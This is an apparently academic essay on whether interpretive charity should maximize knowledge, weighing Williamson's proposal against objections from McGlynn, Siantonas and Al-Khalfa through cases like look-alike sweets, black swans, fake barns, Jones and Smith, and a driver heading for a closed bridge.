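Williamson had already dealt with a slightly different kind of tie. M. G. F. Martin, in *Reupholstering a discipline* (2009), imagined someone attending to two objects that look exactly alike. In Siantonas's version, they are pink sweets side by side. A woman sees both clearly, singles out the one on the left, and thinks, "That is pink." She has no other thoughts about either sweet. Whichever sweet "that" refers to, she knows one thing, so K gives no reason to choose the left one. Asking which sweet she is looking at doesn't help either, because she is looking at both.

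Williamson (2009), in *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg*, answered that the person in the example opens a temporary "mental file", a way of keeping together information about one thing, when she begins to use "that" for the left sweet. McGlynn quotes him as saying that the file's main causal connection is to the left sweet, so it can collect information about that sweet more directly than about the other. For example, if the left sweet rolled off the table, she would think, "That is rolling away," and she would know this only if "that" referred to the left sweet.

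In the actual situation, neither of the sweets rolls anywhere. But Williamson thinks reference is a natural relation, which shouldn't switch from one object to another for no good reason. If "that" would refer to the left sweet whenever she learned something more, it would be arbitrary for it to refer to the right sweet when she happened to learn nothing more.

Siantonas turns this reply into a second clause of the rule:

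1. The correct interpretation is the one that gives the subject the most knowledge.
2. If several interpretations tie for the most knowledge, the correct one is whichever of them would give her the most knowledge in close possible situations.

The second clause seems to give the right answer about Jane. If Jane had not taken the drug, she would have known that Helen was freckled by looking at Helen, so "she" refers to Helen.

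McGlynn says he can't find a counterexample to this reply, but he objects that it leaves the connection between reference and knowledge "so diluted" that it no longer supports Williamson's larger view, on which knowledge is more basic than belief or justification. Someone who rejected that view could still agree that we can usually come to know about the things we refer to. The reply also doesn't answer a sceptic about mountains. If our word "mountain" has its meaning because of what we *would* know in other circumstances, it doesn't follow that we actually know anything about mountains.

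Siantonas sharpens the complaint about explanation. Jane could learn about Helen by continuing to use "she" in the same way, but perhaps only because she is already thinking about Helen. If so, Jane's reference to Helen explains why she could gain this knowledge, and Williamson is wrong to explain the reference by the possible knowledge.

He answers by returning to the nurse who helped to shape Celia's face. Emanuel's thoughts are causally connected to the nurse, and he could meet her and learn about her, but he would then open a new mental file. Only in a strange and distant possibility would he continue the thoughts he began while looking at Celia as if they had been about the nurse all along. When Jane's drug wears off, by contrast, she will naturally go on thinking about the same "she" as she looks at Helen, and she will now know that Helen has freckles. Possible knowledge is therefore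 much closer in Jane's case than in Emanuel's. This is more informative than saying only that Jane has the right kind of causal connection and Emanuel doesn't.

The answer is reasonable, but it still relies heavily on causation. We need causal facts to say which file a new piece of information would enter, and Williamson himself describes the file by its main causal connection. The answer also doesn't weaken McGlynn's point about the sceptic. The first clause still favours actual knowledge where there is any, but the second clause gives no assurance to people who may have no knowledge.

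Siantonas adds his own problem. Suppose a stronger drug blocks all signals from Jane's eyes to the visual parts of her brain. She hallucinates a freckled woman with green eyes while Helen, who happens to look just like that, stands in front of her. Jane is no longer thinking about Helen, since Helen has no effect on her experience. But every interpretation again scores zero, and without the drug Jane would again have known about Helen. If the second clause connects her to Helen in the original case, it seems to do so here too.

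Williamson therefore has to explain why being sober counts as a close possibility with one drug and not with the other. He faces the same question about Kurt, who is in a windowless room but would know that it was raining if he stepped outside.

### Swans and barns

According to Siantonas, the rule also takes too little account of how people would respond to new information. His example is Beatrice, who lives when Europeans are first describing Australia's animals. As a young woman she accepts the sentence "All swans are white," but she stops accepting it as soon as she hears reports of black swans.

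If "swan" meant *European swan* when she was young, her sentence was true, and she had probably seen enough swans to know it. If it meant any swan, the sentence was false. What she knew about particular swans on her local river is the same on both interpretations, so K favours *European swan* by one piece of knowledge.

After the reports arrive, she accepts "Not all swans are white" and "There are swans in Australia." Both are false if she is talking only about European swans, so K now favours the wider meaning, which implies that her word changed its meaning when she heard the news. But the natural description is that she meant the same thing throughout and discovered she had been wrong, and she would probably say so herself.

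Williamson might appeal to naturalness again, which could outweigh the loss of one piece of knowledge, since a group of animals restricted to one continent seems more arbitrary than the whole kind. But suppose Beatrice has a neighbour who has seen the same swans and accepts the same sentences. If he heard about the Australian birds, he would say that they couldn't be swans because they were black. Plausibly, his word never covered them, although hers did. Each category is equally natural whichever neighbour we are interpreting, so naturalness can't explain the difference.

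Another possibility is to maximize knowledge over a whole lifetime. Beatrice's many later beliefs about Australian swans would then outweigh her early generalization, and "swan" would have had the wider meaning from the start. Siantonas replies by imagining that she dies of a sudden illness before the first reports arrive. Over this shorter life, K favours *European swan*. The Beatrice who died and the Beatrice who lived would then have meant different things by "swan" when they were young, though they were exactly alike at the time, and an illness she has not yet caught shouldn't affect what she means.

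Siantonas's other example involves much more knowledge. Rogier is travelling in a country with distinctive barns and invents the word "barnia" for them. On the first day he counts sixteen barnias, all of which are façades. He believes that all barnias are barns, and also that he saw one by a stream, another on a hill, and so on.

If "barnia" applies only to real barns, his general belief may be knowledge, but he has not seen any barnias. If it also covers façades, his general belief is false, but he knows a great deal about the sixteen he saw. K therefore favours the meaning that includes façades. On the fourth day he looks behind one of the buildings, finds nothing there, and says at once, "This is not a barnia." He later takes back what he said about the first sixteen. By the end of the trip, K favours the meaning that covers only real barns.

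Siantonas has set up the story to exclude the possibility that Rogier's new word had no definite meaning until he found out about façades and had to decide what it meant. Rogier rejects the façade as soon as he sees what it is, without stopping to consider what he wants the word to mean. This suggests that he had been using the word for barns all along and had applied it wrongly.

### Maximizing dispositions to know

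Siantonas proposes that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she is best disposed to know things. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, which someone can have even if the occasion never comes. Young Beatrice was already disposed to revise her view of swans if she heard about black ones, and this is equally true in the case where she dies before hearing about them.

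He takes the idea from Williamson's own account of justified belief. On that account, the main standard is that we should believe only what we know. A secondary standard is that we should follow dispositions that normally lead us to meet the main one.

Promises work in a similar way. Suppose you promise to be in London at five and catch a train in good time, but the train breaks down. You haven't kept your promise, but you did what people who keep promises do. If you had instead tried to board a train to Manchester and reached London only because you misread the timetable, you would have kept your promise by luck, and we would be less impressed.

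Suppose your phone shows 9:30 when the time is 10:30, so you can't know the time from it. On one interpretation, you believe what it shows. Your belief is false, but you are following a disposition that usually gives you knowledge. On another, you look at the phone and conclude that it is 10:30, which is true, but you are following a bad disposition. K is zero on both interpretations, and Siantonas's rule favours the first.

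The rule therefore depends on what normally happens, which for Siantonas means what needs no special explanation rather than what happens most often. A family might normally meet at Christmas even if a pandemic, a snowstorm and a broken leg have kept them apart in most recent years, because only their failure to meet needs a special explanation. Similarly, we need a special explanation only when a phone shows the wrong time.

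With this change, Siantonas can distinguish Jane's two drugs. Normally, when Jane attends to the experience that Helen is causing, she learns about Helen, so on the weaker drug she is thinking about Helen. On the stronger drug, Helen isn't causing the experience, and an experience like that would normally come from seeing some freckled woman or other, not Helen in particular.

The verdict on Beatrice's case changes too. If "swan" meant *European swan*, she was right to generalize from all the white swans she had seen, but she also had a bad disposition to conclude, from reports about Australia, that some European swans were not white. If "swan" meant any swan, her generalization was riskier, but she was disposed to correct it when she heard of an exception. She was therefore better disposed to know on the wider meaning. Her neighbour, who would have refused to call the Australian birds swans,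 was better disposed to know on the narrower one. Similar reasoning shows that "barnia" applied only to real barns from the first day.

McGlynn discusses a related repair, suggested by a referee of his paper, on which Jane can refer to Helen because her causal connection to Helen is of a *type* that normally gives people knowledge. McGlynn asks how to decide which type is relevant. Jane's connection to Helen is an instance of seeing a person, and also of seeing a person while on a hallucinogen, but only the first type normally leads to knowledge. He also worries that the repair would be empty if "normal" just meant "such that people gain knowledge".

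Siantonas's account of normality avoids the charge of emptiness, because we can say what needs a special explanation without mentioning knowledge. It does less to settle which type matters. He says that hallucinated people call for a special explanation, which the drug provides, but in a trial of a hallucinogen the researchers expect them. So we have to judge what is normal by how vision works, not how drug trials do, and a full theory would have to justify that choice.

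It would also have to explain how to compare large numbers of dispositions. The comparison is easy in Beatrice's case, because she has two good dispositions on one interpretation and a good and a bad one on the other. It would be harder if a wider meaning gave someone slightly better dispositions in a hundred unlikely situations but a much worse one in a situation she met every day.

Siantonas also argues for his rule directly, because he may have misjudged some of his examples. We store beliefs and rely on them later, often when we can't check whether they are still true. A belief that is true only by luck doesn't serve this purpose well, so beliefs should aim at knowledge. A mind produces beliefs in many different circumstances, and we should judge it by how well it does so in general. Siantonas compares it to a good cello, which we don't think worse of when an out-of-tune orchestra makes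 the concert dreadful.

This is a plausible account of what makes a mind function well. But it supports a conclusion about meaning only if we already accept that the right interpretation of a mind is the one on which it functions best, and only defenders of charity accept that.

### Counting sentences and counting what people know

Al-Khalfa's objection, published in *Ergo* in 2025, would remain even if everyone agreed about what the speaker knew. Al-Khalfa stipulates what the speaker knew and asks whether we can then work out what a name refers to by maximizing knowledge.

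The test case is the man who met Jones at the market and later mistook Smith for him. He knows four things: that Jones is Jones, that Smith is Smith, that Smith is raking leaves, and that Jones was at the market. The table shows which of these facts each of his sentences expresses, depending on what "Jones" refers to. "This guy" always refers to Smith.

| Sentence he accepts | If "Jones" refers to Jones | If "Jones" refers to Smith |
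|---|---|---|
| Jones is Jones | Jones is Jones | Smith is Smith |
| This guy is this guy | Smith is Smith | Smith is Smith |
| Jones is this guy | nothing known | Smith is Smith |
| This guy is Jones | nothing known | Smith is Smith |
| Jones is raking leaves | nothing known | Smith is raking leaves |
| This guy is raking leaves | Smith is raking leaves | Smith is raking leaves |
| Jones was at the market | Jones was at the market | nothing known |
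| This guy was at the market | nothing known | nothing known |
| **Sentences that express knowledge** | **4** | **6** |
| **Different things known** | **4** | **2** |

If we count sentences, Smith leads Jones six to four. Al-Khalfa imagines that a painter has asked the man to memorize every detail of Jones's appearance, and that he spends the day studying Smith by mistake. Each fact he learns about Smith adds two to Smith's score and only one to Jones's, because he accepts a sentence stating it with each of the two expressions. If he learns three more facts, Smith leads twelve to seven. But a day of close observation shouldn't change whom a name refers to.

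The obvious repair is to count each thing the man knows only once. Jones then beats Smith as the referent of "Jones" by four to two, or by seven to five after the day of observation, because if "Jones" refers to Smith, no sentence expresses the man's knowledge that Jones was at the market. This repair assumes that "Jones is raking leaves" and "This guy is raking leaves" express the same proposition when both are about Smith.

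Jones's advantage disappears if the man has another way to refer to Jones. Suppose he also thinks of the person he met at the market as "that guy" and accepts "That guy was at the market." This sentence expresses his knowledge about Jones whatever the name "Jones" refers to, and his sentences about "this guy" already express everything he knows about Smith. The score is now seven to seven, and the name could refer to Smith, or to someone else entirely, without reducing the amount of knowledge his sentences express. Counting sentences instead still favors Smith, by fourteen to eleven.

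Al-Khalfa finds another tie without the extra phrase "that guy". In the rival interpretation, "Jones" refers to Smith and "this guy" refers to Jones. Because the man thinks Jones and Smith are the same person, he accepts the same descriptions with either expression. The swap therefore moves his knowledge from one sentence to another without changing the total, and the correct and swapped interpretations tie at seven on both ways of counting. If he weren't confused, the swap would make his simple sentences about each man false, and the correct interpretation would give him more knowledge.

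A defender of Williamson could question how Al-Khalfa decides that a sentence expresses knowledge. In these models, a sentence expresses knowledge if its content matches something the speaker knows, however he came to accept the sentence. The man accepts "Jones is this guy" because he thinks he recognizes Jones from a distance. If "Jones" refers to Smith, the sentence means only that Smith is Smith, but the man's judgement still rests on a poor look, and he might easily have made it about some other man.

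If this means that the judgement isn't knowledge, then "This guy is Jones" isn't knowledge either, and neither is "Jones is raking leaves", which he accepts only because of the mistaken recognition. Smith's score in the table falls from six to three, so Jones wins by four to three.

This reply assumes that the man's judgement would have been false if he had been looking at another man. That holds only if "Jones" would still have referred to Smith or to Jones. If the name would have referred to whichever man he was looking at, the judgement would have been true every time. A defender therefore has to explain why the name's reference wouldn't shift in this way, perhaps by appealing to natural reference, as Williamson did with the sweets.

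Siantonas's rule offers another reply. If the man learned that he had been watching Smith, he would say, "Then Jones isn't raking leaves." This is a sensible correction if "Jones" refers to Jones, but if it refers to Smith, accurate information would lead him to give up a true belief. He is therefore better disposed to know if "Jones" refers to Jones. Jackman's weights rely on the same disposition.

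### Pooling a community's knowledge

Williamson thinks the meanings of public words depend on how a whole community uses them, so perhaps one man's confusion shouldn't matter. Al-Khalfa considers two ways of extending the rule to a community.

One repair is to pool every sentence that anybody accepts and everything that anybody knows, and treat the pool as if it belonged to one person. The same problems can arise for this imaginary person. If enough people have mistaken Smith for Jones and learned a lot about Smith, counting sentences will favour Smith as the referent of "Jones". Counting distinct pieces of knowledge instead will still produce ties if people have other ways to refer to Jones.

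The other way is to score each person separately and add up the results. Suppose 30 of a community's 100 members mistake Smith for Jones and each learn 100 facts about him in a day. If we count sentences, those 30 people add 3,000 points to the interpretation on which "Jones" refers to Jones, and 6,000 to the one on which it refers to Smith.

Each of the 100 members also knows ten facts about Jones, which gives the correct interpretation another 1,000 points. The 70 people who aren't confused accept "Jones is not this guy", which adds 70 more. Smith is still ahead by 1,930, so a misinformed minority has changed the meaning of the name for everyone in one day. If we count different pieces of knowledge instead, each person's scores are tied whenever they have another expression for Jones, so adding those scores together still gives a tie.

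*Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism* describes a case in which the community's usage is clear, but an individual would know more if we ignored that usage when interpreting him. Alfred is a mathematician whose community uses "polygon" for any closed figure with straight sides, and he knows that triangles are polygons. Over the years, other people begin to use the word only for figures with five or more sides. Alfred doesn't notice the change and goes on saying that triangles are polygons.

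Once the new usage is established, we would normally take Alfred at his word and say that he has a false belief. But he would know more if we took him to be using "polygon" in the old sense, so K can favour the old sense. Maximizing the community's knowledge makes no difference, because a community's knowledge depends on what its members know, and giving Alfred a private meaning increases his knowledge without reducing anyone else's.

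One reply is that the old sense would give him false beliefs about how other people use the word. It would, but false beliefs don't count against an interpretation under K, and he might have few beliefs about other people's usage and many about polygons.

Siantonas's rule may do better here. If someone told Alfred about the new usage, he would say that triangles aren't polygons, and this disposition to correct himself counts in favour of the new sense. *Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism* discusses a similar reply and points out that nothing in mathematics has shown Alfred to be wrong. He would change his mind only because he wants to use words as other people do. That wish is a good reason to interpret him in line with his community, but it isn't the same as wanting to know as much as possible. So we may need a separate principle that people's words usually have their public meanings.

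### Names that change, and true belief

Maximizing knowledge might explain why some names change their reference, even if it can't explain why a name keeps its reference. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. On a traditional account, Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, and later speakers followed him.

Al-Khalfa imagines that he settles on the island and lives there until he is eighty. Soon after he lands, he is still referring to the mainland by "Madagascar", though he has mistaken the island for it. By the time he is old, the name seems to refer to the island. Neither way of counting gets both stages right:

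| Stage | Intuitive referent | Counting sentences | Counting different things known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after landing | mainland | island, 6 to 5 | mainland, 5 to 2 |
| In old age | island | island, 12 to 8 | mainland, 8 to 5 |

Counting sentences gives the right answer when he is old because he has learned so much about the island. But he would get the same score if he had learned it all on his first day, when the name still referred to the mainland, so the rule doesn't explain why the passage of time matters.

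So far, Al-Khalfa has taken the speaker's knowledge as given and used it to interpret his words, but Williamson wants to interpret thought and language together. Al-Khalfa replies that this doesn't help, because two complete interpretations can still credit the speaker with the same knowledge and differ only in how they interpret the name "Jones".

This is a good objection to a rule based only on the set of things a person knows. It is less decisive if we count his states of mind, as Williamson and Siantonas do. The state he would express by "Jones was at the market" is knowledge on one interpretation and a false belief on the other, so the totals can differ. But he also has two states for each thing he learns about Smith, and counting them separately restores the original result, with Smith ahead six to four. Williamson would then need to reply that beliefs based on the mistaken recognition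 aren't knowledge, or to appeal to dispositions, much as Siantonas does.

In the conclusion of *Fixing Reference by Maximising Knowledge*, the draft of the *Ergo* paper, Al-Khalfa allows that a more complex theory of charity might still include something like knowledge maximization. The models also favor the rule in one respect, because nearly every word other than the name has its ordinary meaning from the start. This excludes interpretations like Båve's, on which every sentence means that 1 = 1.

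None of this favours maximizing true belief instead. The man truly believes everything he knows about Jones and Smith, so we can replace "known" with "truly believed" in every model without changing the scores. The errors come from his accepting the same thing in two forms, or from his having two expressions for one person, and not from any difference between knowledge and true belief.

In reply, someone who maximizes knowledge can try to exclude beliefs that rest on the man's poor look at Smith, because a true belief reached that way may not be knowledge. This reply isn't available to someone who simply counts true beliefs, since they have to include these.

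## A subject who lacks the interpreter's evidence

The man who mistook Smith for Jones was confused about whom he was looking at. More often, people are wrong only because something has changed and they haven't heard about it yet. An interpreter who has heard about the change then has to decide whether to treat them as knowing about it too.

### Ana and the closed bridge

Ana is driving to a town on the far side of a river. She crossed the bridge yesterday and nothing seemed wrong with it, but an hour ago engineers found a crack and closed it. Her road has no warning signs, her radio is off and nobody has called her. The interpreter knows that the bridge is closed, and she also knows that Ana has had no way to find out. She compares two readings of what Ana is doing:

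- **Reading F** (Ana's belief is false): Ana believes that the bridge is open, and she wants to reach the town quickly.
- **Reading C** (Ana's belief is correct): Ana believes that the bridge is closed, and she wants to visit the riverbank.

Either reading explains why Ana is on this road. Assume that the two readings agree about everything else, and so give her the same twenty other pieces of knowledge, such as that it is Tuesday and that the town is across the river. Most of us would choose F without thinking, but not every rule leads to that choice.

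| Rule | Score for F | Score for C | Favoured reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth maximization | 20 | 21 | C |
| Agreement maximization, if the interpreter knows about the closure | 20 | 21 | C |
| Agreement maximization, if the interpreter thinks the bridge is open | 21 | 20 | F |
| Knowledge maximization | 20 | 20 | neither |
| Tie-breaking clause: knowledge in close situations where the bridge is open | 21 | 20 | F |
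| Principle of humanity | no count | no count | F |
| Rationality maximization | no count | no count | F |

The agreement scores assume that the interpreter shares Ana's twenty other beliefs.

Truth maximization favours C because the bridge is closed. Looking at the rest of Ana's thought doesn't help here the way it did with Paul at the party, because C doesn't make her wrong about anything. F adds more false beliefs, since a driver who thinks the bridge is open will also think that she is on the fastest route and that she will be in town by noon. If we count those two false beliefs and the true ones that replace them under C, C scores 23 and F scores 20.

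On the constitutive reading, the result is even stranger, because Ana's beliefs and desires change when the barrier moves, although she notices nothing. Before the engineers arrived, F had the higher score, so she believed that the bridge was open. When they lowered the barrier, she began to believe that the bridge was closed and lost interest in reaching the town. When they raise the barrier again, she will regain her earlier belief and desire.

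A neighbour who hasn't heard about the closure gets the right answer by maximizing agreement, but only because he shares Ana's mistake. If someone tells him about the crack in the bridge, he will have to switch to C, even though he has learned nothing new about her. Davidson's other description of correspondence does better here. On that description, the speaker responds to whatever the interpreter would respond to in similar circumstances, and nobody on Ana's road could respond to a crack several miles away.

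### Why knowledge produces a tie

Under K, a belief of Ana's that merely happens to be true doesn't count in favor of C. She hasn't heard about the closure, so she would have believed that the bridge was closed even if the engineers had found no crack. Her false belief on F doesn't count against F either, because K doesn't penalize false beliefs. Knowledge maximization therefore removes the interpreter's reason for choosing C but provides no reason to choose F.

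An example from *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson 2022) helps explain the tie. If you know that you didn't eat the banana, you can be sure that I don't know you ate it, but you may still wonder whether I believe you did. Similarly, Ana's interpreter knows that the bridge is closed, so she can be sure that Ana doesn't know it is open. She can also be sure that Ana doesn't know it is closed, because no news has reached Ana. These conclusions leave open whether Ana believes the bridge is open, believes it is closed, or has no opinion.

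Ana could break the tie by talking. If she tells a passenger "The bridge is open," an interpreter who prefers C must either call her insincere or take "open" to mean *closed*. She may also use "open" to express four of her twenty pieces of knowledge, such as that the bakery is open on Tuesdays. If "open" meant *closed*, those four sentences would be false, and F would win by 20 to 16.

The same argument could apply to a silent Ana if, as Siantonas thinks, beliefs consist of recurring concepts. But something would first have to determine that the belief guiding her drive contains the concept she applies to the bakery. An interpreter who has seen only the drive can't tell whether it does.

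Otherwise a defender of K needs the tie-breaking clause, which compares how much Ana would know in close possible situations. If the engineers had found no crack, then on F she would have known that the bridge was open, since she crossed it yesterday and bridges rarely close overnight, whereas on C she would have been wrong. Situations where she hears the news don't favour C, because she would then know about the closure on either reading.

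The safety requirement on knowledge complicates this. If a situation with an open bridge is close to the actual one, then presumably the actual one, where Ana's belief is false, is close to it. Her belief would therefore be unsafe even with the bridge open, and she wouldn't know. So the clause has to cover slightly more distant situations than safety does, ones in which the bridge was sound and in no danger of closing. Siantonas's rule about dispositions avoids the difficulty, because relying on yesterday's crossing *normally* gives people knowledge, whatever happened this morning.

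Humanity and rationality lead to F without any of this. If we were on that road, we would expect a bridge we crossed yesterday to be open, provided we set aside what we have since heard about the crack, as Lewis tells us to. Ana's evidence also supports F, while on C she believes for no reason that the bridge has closed. But a defender of rationality must count fit with the evidence as part of being rational. Ana's beliefs on C are consistent and she acts sensibly on them, so structural rationality alone wouldn't exclude C, just as it didn't exclude Lucy's belief in the void.

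### The wrong belief brings a wrong desire

Suppose the trip takes 20 minutes by the bridge, 35 by the motorway, and 55 if Ana drives to the river and has to turn back. A driver who wanted to arrive quickly and believed the bridge was closed would take the motorway, but Ana hasn't. An interpreter who insists that Ana believes the bridge is closed must therefore attribute a different aim to her, such as visiting the riverbank. Although the interpreter has never seen Ana show any interest in the river, she has inferred that interest from her own information about the bridge.

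The invented desire does not count against C under T, A or K, since all three count only beliefs. But it matters at least as much as the belief to anyone who wants to help Ana. If the interpreter accepts F, she should call Ana at once and tell her to turn round. If she accepts C, she might recommend somewhere to park by the water, and Ana would reach the town at least 35 minutes later than planned.

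Ana's behaviour at the barrier can't quite exclude C. If she brakes hard, swears and turns round, F explains this immediately, but a determined interpreter can keep C by adding that Ana only wanted a glimpse of the river and enjoys pretending that closures surprise her. Behaviour can't rule out these desires for the same reason that it couldn't rule out a desire for anteaters to belch. It only forces the interpreter to attribute increasingly odd desires. Williams can object to that, because his rule also concerns what it is reasonable to want.

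Young children make a similar mistake. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a classic experiment in which a child watches Sally put a ball in a box. While Sally is away, Anne hides the ball under a basket. When an experimenter asks where Sally will look for it, three-year-olds tend to say under the basket. Their answers lean towards what they know themselves, so they aren't choosing at random. By age five, children tend to say she will look in the box.

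The children can assume that Sally wants the ball, so they mispredict what she will do when they credit her with their own knowledge. Ana's interpreter already sees what Ana is doing, so the same error leads the interpreter to misjudge what Ana wants.

The effect also appears when children simply judge what someone knows. *When a Circle Becomes the Letter O* reports an experiment in which children aged three to five judged whether a character knew what was inside a toy. Three- and four-year-olds were more accurate when they didn't know the answer themselves. Children who did know overestimated what the character knew, and younger children did so more. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. An informed interpreter who maximized agreement would make the same mistake systematically, attributing their own beliefs to subjects who lack the evidence for them.

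It may come from an efficient way of thinking about other people. Williamson, drawing on work by Robert Gordon, suggests that we keep one map of the world rather than a separate one for each person we meet. We treat others as knowing what is on it and track the exceptions, such as when a bush blocks someone's view. Williamson claims only that, on matters of interest, it is usually easier to start by assuming knowledge and then subtract the exceptions, not that most people know most truths.

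If he is right, an interpreter can credit Ana with knowledge of the closure without effort. Noticing that the news hasn't reached Ana takes some effort, and inferring from Ana's ignorance that she believes the bridge is open takes more.

### No opinion, and a lucky guess

Suppose that Ana is a visitor out for a drive with no particular destination, and that she has never heard of the bridge. The correct reading, N, is that she has no opinion about the bridge and simply likes driving. Truth maximization still favours C, which scores 21 to N's 20. An interpreter can always raise a reading's score by attributing another true belief, even one about a bridge that the person doesn't know exists.

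F, C and N each score 20 points under knowledge maximization, and this time the tie-breaking clause doesn't help. If the bridge were open, a visitor who had never heard of it still wouldn't know it was open, even if she believed it was. So K gives an interpreter no reason to leave out pointless opinions, whether true or false. Rationality maximization does, because Ana has no evidence for an opinion. Siantonas's rule also favours N, since forming beliefs without evidence is a bad disposition for anyone who wants knowledge.

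In the case where Ana crossed the bridge yesterday, a defender of rationality needs the demanding view of evidence that Williams relied on for Lucy's house to favour F over N. On that view, having no opinion would be less reasonable than believing that the bridge is open. The principle of humanity favours F over N without that view, because most of us don't suspend judgment about whether a bridge is open.

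In another variation, Ana knows the bridge well but has heard no news about it. She wakes up convinced, on a hunch, that it has closed and tells a friend, "The bridge is closed today. Let's go and look at the river." C is now correct about both her belief and her desire. K allows C even though the hunch doesn't count as knowledge. An interpreter could avoid attributing the hunch to Ana only by changing the meaning of "closed", which would deny her the knowledge she expresses with that word elsewhere. Rationality maximization also allows C, since the alternatives don't fit what she said.

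But Ana still doesn't *know* that the bridge is closed. Like the man at the weather screen, she is merely right about it. Nagel (2020) distinguishes being right from knowing in *The distinctive character of knowledge*.

Rhesus macaques may be sensitive to something like this difference. Williamson discusses two experiments by Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019), in which monkeys watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. Then, while something blocked the person's view, either the fruit left its box and went straight back in, or the box only opened and closed. In both cases, the fruit ended up where the person had last seen it. When only the box had moved, the monkeys looked longer if the person reached for the wrong box than for the right one, which suggests that they were surprised. When the fruit had moved, they did not look longer if the person reached for the wrong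 box.

If the monkeys had been tracking the person's *beliefs*, they should have expected the person to choose the right box both times, since the person had seen nothing to change their belief about where the fruit was. Williamson concludes that the monkeys stopped treating the person as knowing where the fruit was once it moved, and that putting it back didn't change this. The experimenters prefer to say that the monkeys track an "awareness relation", but he finds it unclear how that differs from knowledge.

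On either description, the monkeys seem to have no expectation about where an ignorant person will reach. An interpreter of Ana who had only K would be in much the same position. She could tell that Ana lacked knowledge about the bridge but would have no reason to expect Ana to act as if it were open.

*Knowledge before belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on how people and animals understand other minds, argues that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. On its account, nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief, and children learn to attribute knowledge earlier. *Knowledge before belief ascription?* (Rakoczy and Proft, 2022) answers "yes and no", depending on the kind of knowledge. Even if the review is entirely right, it supports a claim about how we begin to understand people, not the claim that maximizing knowledge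 is enough to interpret them. Choosing F means attributing a false belief, and attributing belief is the harder of the two abilities.

### When Ana knows more than the interpreter

Often the subject has evidence that the interpreter lacks. Suppose the interpreter heard this morning that engineers were inspecting the bridge but doesn't know what they decided, and so has no opinion about whether it is open. Ana has just spoken to the chief engineer and does know.

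Nobody can know something false, so Phillips and colleagues conclude that we can represent other people as knowing only what we take to be true ourselves. If you think the moon landing was real, you can say that Bob *believes* it was faked, but not that he *knows* it was. Similarly, unless the interpreter accepts that the bridge is open, she can't credit Ana with knowing that it is.

She can, however, credit Ana with knowing *whether* it is open. In the same way, you can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without having any idea where to buy one. If *p* is the proposition that the bridge is open, the two attributions come apart as follows:

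- Ana **knows that** *p* only if *p* is true, so anyone who says this must accept *p*.
- Ana **knows whether** *p* if she knows that *p* or knows that not-*p*. Someone can say this without accepting either.

Knowing whether is what makes other people useful as sources. As Williamson puts it, if you want to know whether something is so and can't see for yourself, what matters to you is whether I know. Ana's interpreter can learn about the bridge by reasoning like this:

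1. Ana has just spoken to the chief engineer, so she knows whether the bridge is open.
2. She is hurrying to a wedding in the town and has taken the bridge road, so she doesn't believe that the bridge is closed.
3. If she knew that it was closed, she would believe that it was closed, so she doesn't know that.
4. She therefore knows that it is open, and so it is open.

The argument depends on the interpreter knowing about the wedding. If she couldn't tell whether Ana was going to a wedding or to the riverbank, she would know that the correct reading gives Ana 21 pieces of knowledge, but not whether that reading was F or C. To find out, she would need evidence about either the bridge or Ana's plans.

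Even so, K gives a better result for Ana than A does. The interpreter has no opinion about the bridge, so under A Ana gets no more credit for her knowledge than the moss expert did for his. Under K, the interpreter can accept that Ana knows one more thing without being able to say what it is.

An interpreter who is confident and wrong faces a harder problem. Suppose the bridge was closed an hour ago and she believes it still is, but the engineers have since reopened it and told Ana. F gives Ana 21 pieces of knowledge, but the interpreter will count only 20 because she thinks Ana's belief about the bridge is false. She can't say that Ana knows whether the bridge is open while she still thinks Ana is wrong about it.

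K is the right standard in this case, since it counts what Ana knows, but, as with T, the interpreter has to apply it using her own mistaken beliefs. She might correct them by asking how she and Ana each got their information. Ana's comes from a call a few minutes ago, while the interpreter's is an hour old. If the interpreter only counts what she takes to be true, she has no reason to make that comparison.

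### Stone Age people and quantum mechanics

Williamson's best-known example of an interpreter who attributes too much of their own knowledge to others involves a Stone Age community that lacks nearly all of our science. Its members accept many sentences about why thunder rolls and rivers flood, and we could pair these sentences with truths of quantum mechanics without disturbing the structure of their language. Williamson complains that Davidson's principle of charity gives us a reason to interpret the sentences this way.

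Suppose that they know 100 everyday things about food, weather and each other, and that they also accept 30 sentences of theory. The options match the three readings of Ana:

| What the theory sentences express | True beliefs | Knowledge | Matching reading of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truths of quantum mechanics | 130 | 100 | C |
| The false theories of their day | 100 | 100 | F |
| No theories at all | 100 | 100 | N |

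Truth maximization favours the interpretation on which the subjects believe quantum mechanics, because it gives them 30 more true beliefs. Knowledge maximization does not count those 30 beliefs, because people without instruments or the necessary mathematics could have been right only by luck.

Williamson relies on naturalness to keep K itself from favouring the quantum interpretation. It isn't obvious how naturalness could do this, since charge and spin are about as natural as properties get. Presumably the connection between the word and the property is unnatural. On the quantum interpretation, a word that people use when they hear thunder would refer to the spin of electrons, even though spin makes no difference to when they use the word.

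McGlynn replies in a footnote that this solves only half of the problem. Naturalness may stop us from crediting Stone Age people with our physics, but it can't explain why we credit them with the theories they did hold, which were largely false. An interpretation on which they had no theories scores the same under K, which is the tie between F and N again. The tie-breaking clause helps less here than it did with Ana. It is easy to find a close situation in which the bridge stayed open, but if the community thought that a huge animal in the sky made the thunder, no close situation contains such an animal for them to know about.

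Williamson's defenders can make some progress by pointing out that if these people said, "A big animal is growling up there," they used words they also applied to bears. To make the sentence true, or to treat it as meaningless, we would have to reinterpret "big", "animal" and "growling", and so attribute less knowledge about bears to them. K therefore favours attributing the false theory, much as it left Tom with a false belief about bloofs. This argument works less well for a theory whose vocabulary people used for nothing else.

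Siantonas's rule might cover more of these cases. When people hear a growl and conclude that an animal is nearby, they exercise a disposition that normally gives them knowledge and has kept them away from bears. If they heard thunder and concluded nothing, we would have to explain why this disposition did not operate. The rule could then favour attributing the false theory, but only if the response to thunder counts as an exercise of the same disposition. Someone could reasonably object that hearing a noise from the clouds is a different kind of case.

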